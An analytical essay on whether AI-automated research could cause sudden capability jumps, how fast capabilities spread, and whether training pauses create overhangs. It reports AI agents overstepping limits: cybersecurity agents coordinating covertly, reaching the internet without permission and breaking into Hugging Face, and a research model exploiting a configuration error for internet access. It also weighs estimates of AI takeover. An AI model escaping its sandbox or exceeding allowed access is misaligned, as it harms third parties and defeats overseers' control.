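Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration could be brief, because any part of training that AI can't improve could become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad warns about. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as making models run faster, and less with new designs. AI could also become much better at AI research and other easily checked work, such as mathematics, without improving as quickly at the messier jobs that make up most of the economy.

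### What full automation would change

The estimates of r above 1 don't contradict this result, because they are based on the assumption that AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. Today, even on the generous survey figure, a doubling increases the workforce by only about 50%. The table compares the value of r needed in different circumstances. I is the increase in research effort from one doubling of software efficiency.

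| Circumstances | I | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, at 9 percent per point | 48 percent | 1.8 |
| Full automation, with compute no constraint | 100 percent | 1 |
| Full automation, with equal weights and a ρ of 0 | 41 percent | 2 |
| The same with a ρ of −0.2, after labour has grown 900-fold | 15 percent | 4.9 |
| Full automation, with experiments that get cheaper as software improves | 100 percent | 1 |

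Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, are high enough for acceleration in two of these cases and mostly too low in the others. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, because research would still need experiments even if it no longer needed human labour.

If compute and labour are complements and the number of experiments is fixed, the r needed keeps rising as the workforce grows. Whitfill and Wu show that an unlimited explosion would then require each proportional gain in software to make the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible because human researchers working alone could have set off an explosion under the same condition.

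A large temporary speed-up is much easier. With a ρ of −0.2, replacing human researchers with 900 times as much AI labour would still make software progress about ten times as fast at first. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence of AI speeding up research comes from Anthropic. The company gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, and METR published its findings in November. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively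 attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

This effect is much larger than some observers expected. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher partly because it included unreleased models.

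Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from software and that hardware's contribution has stayed the same. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, software progress must be about 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast.

However, the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with clear answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, making the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative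 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster.

More importantly, Anthropic's stock of chips was growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but ordinary growth may have provided the compute for the experiments that AI-assisted researchers needed. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

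Staff surveys give much higher numbers. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this could mean that the feedback has passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. At 15 percent per point, productivity doubles in about five points, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if the internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. But Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and the polls were informal.

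A compute bottleneck would produce the gap between 12-fold productivity and roughly doubled progress. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, for example, 12 times the labour makes progress only 2.4 times as fast. But exaggerated answers would produce the same gap, as would a delay between faster work and better models, or people using AI to do more of the work that matters least. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but much of that code may have had little effect on the company's models.

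Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Recent models also usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging tasks.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In an early version of its share-sale prospectus, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it amended the prospectus on 10 November to say it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2,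 probably hadn't reached the threshold. METR thinks Anthropic's warning may have come late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Progress can double without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses the ratio of the extra research that an improvement makes possible to the extra difficulty of finding the next one. If this ratio is above 1, improvements build on one another, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. The ratio can be above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and a company with plenty of chips and staff can improve its models very quickly even when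 the ratio is below 1.

The ratio can also be above 1 for the industry when it is below 1 for every company. Suppose each of three companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.2 from each of its two rivals, through published papers or employees who change jobs. The combined ratio is 1.1, but measurements at Anthropic alone would not show this.

An experiment inside a company could separate the effects of labour and compute more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute. The answers could show whether extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies. But they could hardly distinguish a ρ of −0.2 from a ρ of 0. With equal weights,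 doubling the labour would speed up research by 40 percent if ρ were −0.2 and by 41 percent if it were 0, and the difference would become large only after AI had multiplied the workforce many times.

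## How much time society would have to adapt

Faster progress inside AI companies could leave everyone else less time to adapt. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments can't permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, so they should use the delay to prepare.

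How much society can adapt in time depends on four dates. The first is when a credible warning appears, which might be a test in which a weaker system almost succeeds. The second, some time later, is when one developer has the capability. The third is when the capability is widely available, so that small criminal groups can use it as well as large companies can. The fourth is when protective measures start working, which can happen before or after any of the others.

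Toner's buffer runs from the warning to wide availability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe a shorter "critical period", which starts when a developer first discovers the capability. They point out that the warning may come only after release, because developers who don't test a model thoroughly may not discover a dangerous ability before then.

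*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how it spreads. One of its examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving him access to a company's secrets. The company can make this harder to attempt by keeping employees' contact details private, make it less likely to succeed by training staff to recognise such emails, and limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents among the real ones.

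For any one measure, the period in which society is exposed is

exposure = date when work starts + time the work takes − date of wide availability

A negative result means that the measure is ready in time.

### Finding software flaws on each course

Finding security flaws in software is a useful example because attackers and defenders both want to do it. AI systems can already do it to some extent. In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

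Suppose a future system can find a serious flaw in almost any widely used program within a day. The table gives the four dates for this capability, in months from the day the first developer has it. It also includes two protective measures. Browser makers need two months to find and fix flaws in their browsers using the new system, so they can't start until it exists. Power companies need 24 months to replace old control equipment, but they can start as soon as they get a warning.

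| | Compute-paced progress | Late breakthrough | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 24 months before | month 1 | month 2 |
| First developer has the capability | month 0 | month 0 | month 0 |
| Wide availability | month 18 | month 4 | month 4 |
| Adaptation time | 42 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Browser makers finish | month 2 | month 3 | month 4 |
| Power companies finish | month 0 | month 25 | month 26 |

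These dates are illustrations. Only the four-month delay before wide availability, in the last two columns, comes from a measurement, which was for AI models in general.

With compute-paced progress, weaker systems find simpler flaws for two years beforehand, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. Searching one program costs $1 million at first, which a browser maker can afford but a small criminal group can't. If such a group can pay $1,000 and the price falls 100-fold a year, it has to wait 18 months. At the rates AI prices have fallen so far, the wait could be from one year to a little over three.

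After a late breakthrough, outsiders learn about the capability only when the developer announces it. Existing chips can run the system cheaply, so attackers only have to wait for somebody to copy or publish the method. The browser makers finish with a month to spare, but attackers can exploit the power companies' old equipment for 21 months.

With automated research, outsiders may know that AI is speeding up research without knowing which abilities the research will produce. In this example, they learn about the ability after two months. The browser makers finish adapting just as attackers get the ability, and the power companies are exposed for 22 months.

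The first developer could help the browser makers by giving them the system before announcing it, so that they would finish in month 2 on every course. It could do much less for the power companies, because their work takes far longer than the delay before wide availability. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues also suggest backup systems and plans for rapid repair. These help whichever flaw an attacker uses, so people can start on them without warning of a particular capability, which makes them especially valuable if a jump is possible.

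### How quickly capabilities spread

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, a figure Chan and colleagues cite. Developers publish the parameters of open-weight models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without the developer's supervision. The four-month estimate is for models overall, and hacking ability could spread faster or slower.

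The delay is much longer if small organisations have to train a model themselves. As computation becomes cheaper and more efficient, more people can gradually reach a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the "access effect". Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

If catch-up progress continues at its median rate of 16-fold a year and computation keeps getting cheaper, a language model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million after about 2.3 years. If software improved only threefold a year, the same drop in cost would take about five years.

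Open-weight models arrive sooner because their developers also have large budgets and give away the models they train. These developers can also copy the leaders' innovations or, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes, train on text that the leaders' models generate.

A model that anyone can download may still be too big for an ordinary computer. Toner says that something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies this kind of spread and counts models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute. Developers can shrink these models further by storing each parameter less precisely. At four bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a high-end gaming chip. The paper points out that the harmful campaigns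 it examines need only modest compute, which is a problem for safety rules designed around the largest models.

Leaks and theft can shorten the delay further. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. They add that a small team with a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

A software advance could even eliminate the delay. Toner worries that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If the technique were published, everyone with such a model could use it immediately, and governments would get no period in which only a few careful companies had the capability.

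### The benefits and cost of scarce hardware

When compute is scarce, a developer has to obtain more chips before it can run many copies of a new system, and outsiders can see at least some of the construction. Because the first copies are expensive, customers use them mainly for their most valuable work. The price then falls over months or years, so people can learn from early accidents and attacks while these are still rare.

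Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen describe a stronger version of this protection. Suppose developers couldn't build AI capable of taking over from human governments until they had used AI to raise chip production to more than ten times its existing trend. They would have to wait for new chip factories. By then, AI would also have to play a large part in the world economy, which would make its power obvious to everyone. The developers would depend on suppliers such as ASML, a Dutch company that makes essential chip-making machines, so ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in how the developers used AI.

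Greenblatt and Mallen don't expect society to get this protection. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they estimate a 75 percent chance that developers could build AI capable of a takeover without the tenfold increase in chip production, and about a 60 percent chance that they actually would. They say they might well change these numbers on reflection. One commenter objects that hardware and software have historically advanced together, and sees no reason for software to pull ahead at that particular level of capability.

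Scarce hardware also gives its owners power. Efficiency gains let small developers catch up with older capabilities, but they also let large developers train better models, which Pilz and colleagues call the "performance effect". Large developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first. They may have no competition for a while, and they can stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

In the invented example, only organisations that can spend about $1 million per search have the new capability at first. They include browser makers fixing their own products, and might include governments looking for ways to spy on people. The high price keeps out ordinary criminals but not rich attackers.

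Large developers could use their lead to protect others, since they can run better models, and more copies of them, than most attackers. But Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may have little incentive to do this, so governments might have to pay them. A better model also helps less once extra capability no longer makes much difference to the task.

### A jump inside one company

A software jump removes much of this protection, because the developer already has the chips it needs and may not have to build anything or persuade a supplier to cooperate. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant AI systems internally first, so they could automate a large part of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies have to measure. METR's measurements at Anthropic depended on the company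 agreeing to share its data.

A company might not keep a jump secret. Selling a much better system could bring in a lot of money, and employees might talk. But if the system were good at AI research, the company would have a reason to use most of its chips for research before offering the system to customers.

An intelligence explosion could give a few people a great deal of power. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. In their view, an intelligence explosion could let a country turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Automation could also let someone seize control of a government with help from fewer people.

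Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong made a similar argument about governments in 2011. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so a technological lead can last for years even when spies help the countries that are behind. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could put a country many generations of technology ahead. At ten times the normal pace, for example, it would make five years' progress in six months.

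The reasoning in their extended abstract suggests that spare hardware would make a race more dangerous, because with more compute, AI systems could run so fast, or in such large numbers, that people could no longer supervise them in detail. The abstract doesn't compare races limited by hardware with races limited by software.

Shulman and Armstrong also expected AI treaties to be harder to enforce than nuclear ones. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Today's largest training runs also need large, recognisable equipment, which inspectors could look for. This would no longer help them if a breakthrough let a small group do the same work on a few ordinary chips.

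When capabilities spread more slowly, misuse is easier to prevent but power is more concentrated. Suppose that automated research lets one company make three years of progress in a year, while open-weight developers start four months behind and continue at the old pace. A capability that the leader reaches at the end of the year would take another 28 months to appear in open-weight models. Defenders would have much longer to prepare for criminals, as long as the leader told them what was coming and nobody stole the model. But everyone would also have to trust the leader for more than two years.

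### Digital and physical defences

A few months' warning helps some defenders more than others. Chan and colleagues expect threats and defences to keep pace with each other in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. A system that finds a flaw may also be able to write the fix, which a software company can send to millions of computers in a day. They note that organisations' own procedures may still slow defenders down.

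Biology is different because a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. AI could help people design both faster, but if designing a vaccine takes two months and the remaining steps take ten, even instant design would only cut the total from twelve months to ten.

Attackers face physical obstacles as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material more effectively. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases more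 closely and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many different pathogens. All of this takes time, but it can start before AI systems become more capable.

Scarce compute gives little protection against some biological risks. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Training it took about 10²⁰ FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year. They think similar tools could be crucial in developing biological weapons. Anyone monitoring only the largest data centres would probably miss the development of such a tool.

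Other defences are slow because people have to agree on them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, while people think at their normal speed. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

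AI advisers might help people decide faster, but institutions also have fixed schedules, such as elections and parliamentary sessions. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare emergency plans and legal safeguards in advance and put them into effect when evidence of danger appears. In the invented example, the power companies would similarly order their new equipment before hearing of a specific threat.

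### Whether institutions set the pace

In a 2025 guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers create it. They think much of the debate about the speed of AI progress misses this. Companies have to turn a model into useful products. People then have to learn to use them, and organisations may have to change their procedures or wait for new laws.

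They expect these steps to keep AI's effects gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They expect the same of self-improving AI, because a system can't remove an obstacle in the outside world just by improving its own design. If they are right, it matters much less for the economy whether hardware or software is the scarce input.

There is good evidence that people adopt AI slowly. According to the guide, hardly any ChatGPT users were using reasoning models nearly a year after OpenAI introduced them, and this changed only when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more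 productive. These figures are for 2024, and use has probably grown since.

But some organisations change much faster than the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. For AI research to accelerate, only a few companies like this need to adopt AI quickly. Chan and colleagues agree that the wider effects could still be slow, because even superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators.

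Slow adoption is less reassuring when somebody wants to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of changing an organisation. Defenders often do, so slow adoption delays protective measures without necessarily delaying attacks. A criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need to find the money, hire specialists and replace equipment it uses every day to protect itself.

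Their case for optimism about misuse is that defenders may benefit more than attackers from the same tools. Software developers have long used programs called fuzzers, which feed other software many unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. Fuzzers can search for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a program's developers have better access to its inner workings than attackers do.

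This is good evidence that defenders can come out ahead in the long run, but weaker evidence about the first few months after a sudden jump. Kapoor and Narayanan say the early internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping websites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they think existing efforts to help defenders are insufficient.

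They still prefer strengthening these defences to restricting access to AI. They think restrictions could gain a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could destabilise a country that relied on them. So even on their view, a software jump could be more dangerous than gradual progress if it came before hospitals and power companies had improved their defences. Toner also favours preparation over long-term restrictions, but she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and AI systems that people might not be able to control.

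## Whether slowing AI development stores up a later jump

If society can't adapt quickly enough, an obvious response is to slow AI development down. Governments could ban the largest training runs for a few years, for example. But some people argue that a pause could backfire by creating a hardware overhang, so that progress would be sudden when it resumed. Their argument has four steps:

1. A pause stops developers from training more capable models, but chip companies keep making more and better chips.
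2. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use those chips to train much larger models.
3. Capability jumps towards the level it would have reached without the pause.
4. The jump is more dangerous than steady progress would have been, because society has had no time to get used to the systems in between.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) uses a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban to illustrate how slowing AI development could lead to a later jump. It adds that safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models.

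The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people draw different conclusions from the argument. Some think a pause would be worse than no pause. Others think only that it would help less than its length suggests, a weaker claim that doesn't require the argument's last step.

### From Sandberg to Altman

In 2010, Sandberg advised looking for the software sooner, while hardware was still scarce. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he also lists deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution against a late breakthrough, then asks who would want to do that.

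In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman used the same idea to defend moving quickly. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Altman thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. An early arrival made slow improvement more likely, he wrote, "due to less of a compute overhang". He also expected that developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

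One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* was puzzled by Altman's claim. Developers in 2023 could still use far more compute than they did, so an early arrival seemed to imply a large overhang. The reader's point still holds, because even the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI hardware. Altman's claim makes more sense as a comparison with a later date, when there would be even more chips.

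Altman's own plans fit the argument badly. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticises him for trying to expand the chip supply after warning about an overhang. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. This is a good reason to doubt that fear of an overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

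### The arithmetic of a one-year pause

Suppose governments everywhere ban training runs larger than any so far, and lift the ban after exactly a year. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold during the ban:

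2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

In an ordinary year, effective compute grows about 15-fold if training compute grows fivefold and software improves threefold. A 3.3-fold increase therefore equals about 5.3 months of ordinary progress (12 × log 3.3 / log 15). The table gives the same calculation for other assumptions.

| During the year | Increase available when the ban ends | Ordinary progress this equals | Delay that remains |
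|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock and software both stand still | none | none | 12 months |
| Chip stock grows half as much as usual, software stands still | 2.1 times | 3.4 months | 8.6 months |
| Chip stock stands still, software improves | 3 times | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| Chip stock grows as usual, software stands still | 3.3 times | 5.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Chip stock grows as usual, software improves | 9.8 times | 10.1 months | 1.9 months |
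| The same, and the developer also takes a larger share of the chips | 15 times | 12 months | none |

On these assumptions, a pause never makes a capability arrive earlier. At worst, the developer catches up completely, and society goes a year without new systems and then gets a year's progress in one step.

The top and bottom rows match two simple models in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In one, progress resumes at its old rate after a pause, so a year's pause delays everything by a year. In the other, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the real outcome to fall somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers mainly need chips to catch up. If it would have been much worse, they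 also need the software research that a strict pause would prevent.

The ban in this example applies only to large training runs, so researchers could keep testing ideas on smaller models. That makes the lower rows more realistic, unless the most valuable ideas work only at large scale.

But chip purchases could fall a lot, because AI developers are among the main customers. If a developer could spend no more on its largest run than it did before the ban, cheaper computation would give it 1.3 times as much compute after a year, equivalent to a little over a month of ordinary progress.

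Some estimates of the jump after a pause may overstate how quickly compute gets cheaper. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars buys 64 times as much compute. If compute per dollar instead grows 1.3-fold a year, it increases only 2.2-fold over three years.

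A longer pause could still lead to a large jump in progress afterwards. If chips kept accumulating at the usual rate for five years, the stock would grow about 380-fold. Even if software did not improve, developers could then make more than two years of ordinary progress at once.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. If a one-year pause began just before AI could take over AI research, developers would end it with 3.3 times as many chips to run both AI researchers and their experiments. Automated research could then start up to 3.3 times as fast as it would have without the pause. A jump in research speed could have much larger effects than a single jump in model size.

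### What the extra time is worth

On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for racing ahead because they doubt that an early start would keep progress gradual. Even an AI that needed a large part of the world's compute might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand faster and smarter systems. They think AI could become far more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

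Their main objection is that nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that building more capable systems as early as possible won't solve it. Soares has also argued that alignment research needs work that has to be done in sequence. If he is right, extra years are valuable even if the systems available to study don't improve.

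In his essay, Altman takes the other side of this disagreement and says OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If new models reveal problems that older ones don't have, a month of safety work may be more useful while models are improving than while they stay the same.

If chips accumulate as usual during a year's pause but software stands still, developers will jump afterwards to the level they would have reached in 5.3 months without the pause. Safety researchers therefore get either 12 months with today's models or 5.3 months with improving ones. The pause leaves them worse off only if a month with improving models is more than about 2.3 times as useful to them as a month with today's. If software research continues during the pause, the choice is between 12 months and 10.1, and the threshold falls to 1.2 times.

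Any delay helps with work that only needs more time, such as replacing a power company's old control equipment or debating a new law in parliament. But defenders who need a new model to find flaws in their own software lose some of the time they could have spent using slightly weaker versions.

The answer can also change over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong. If so, a pause makes more sense now than it did in 2023, because safety researchers can use it to study models that already show many of the relevant problems.

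### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mainly from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries, but didn't find a good one. A clear precedent would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend because an important input had kept improving.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite get back to the old trend. Few people had a financial reason to build such cars, so builders may have taken longer to try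 the new engines than a richer industry would have.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but a technical problem caused their pause. Engineers needed three improvements at the same time to reach the next generation of cables, and performance rose rapidly once they had them. This is a useful precedent for a late breakthrough, though it shows little about the effects of a ban. The researcher later checked naval shipbuilding between the world wars and found something similar for the United States but not for the other great powers.

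AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. Investors and skilled workers also leave an industry when its future looks doubtful, and the workers are slow to return. If the industry was a major buyer of its most important input, that input will probably improve more slowly too.

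A reader replied to AI Impacts that AI might differ from many other technologies. Their progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop. In AI the bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause.

The history of the land speed record partly supports this reply, since aircraft makers kept improving engines that racing drivers couldn't yet buy. Chip companies also sell to customers who don't do the largest training runs. But cheaper computation doesn't by itself lead to much of a later jump. The larger danger is that companies keep buying huge numbers of chips to run existing models during a ban, then use them for training when it ends.

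### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models in late 2026. OpenAI stopped in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company halted reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluation and internal use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and cut off internet access.

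Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company also moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic didn't stop its other research.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate is plausible because research continued and the chips were still available. For comparison, if the world's stock of AI compute doubles every seven months, it grows by about 15 percent in six weeks. Neither company's pause was long enough to cause much of a later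 jump.

Anthropic's other promise may have more effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the rapid phase of progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period can slow progress more than a longer delay to a single training run because it interrupts the feedback loop in every generation of models.

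The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds 14 days absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Data-centre construction continued during these pauses. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) reports that American developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, down from a record 11.7 in the spring. Most of that quarter came before OpenAI's September pause, so the pause is unlikely to explain the drop. October was the second-biggest month on record for new construction, and its projects included a 720-megawatt building for Anthropic. Developers had 58 gigawatts under construction, compared with 65 already operating.

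Chip sales kept rising too. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Demand for running models partly explains this. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that in the spring, Anthropic limited customers' use at busy times and OpenAI closed its video tool Sora to free up chips. Companies that short of compute would probably keep buying chips through a brief pause in training, but they might not through a five-year ban, because much of their spending depends on investors who expect better models.

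Chips can also pile up without being usable. The Week's *Data centers* reports delays from shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, and quotes a warning that AI companies could end up with more chips than their data centres can hold. If power is the bottleneck when a pause ends, developers can use the accumulated chips only as fast as new power becomes available.

### Buying "an extra year or two"

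In September, Amodei proposed a longer slowdown. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He would start by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then seek limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally seek an agreement with other governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in training infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

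A capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is about 2.6 years away at ordinary growth. To delay it by one year, developers would have to slow growth to about 7-fold a year, or to about 4.6-fold for a two-year delay.

Slower growth has an advantage over a pause, because society still sees the intermediate systems and has longer to learn from each. But like a pause, it can create an overhang. This would happen if chips and algorithms kept improving at the ordinary rate while companies agreed to use only part of the gain. If they reached the critical capability a year late, they could by then train a model with 15 times the effective compute they were using. If they reached it two years late, they could use 225 times as much. Any company that abandoned the agreement could make up the lost time in one step.

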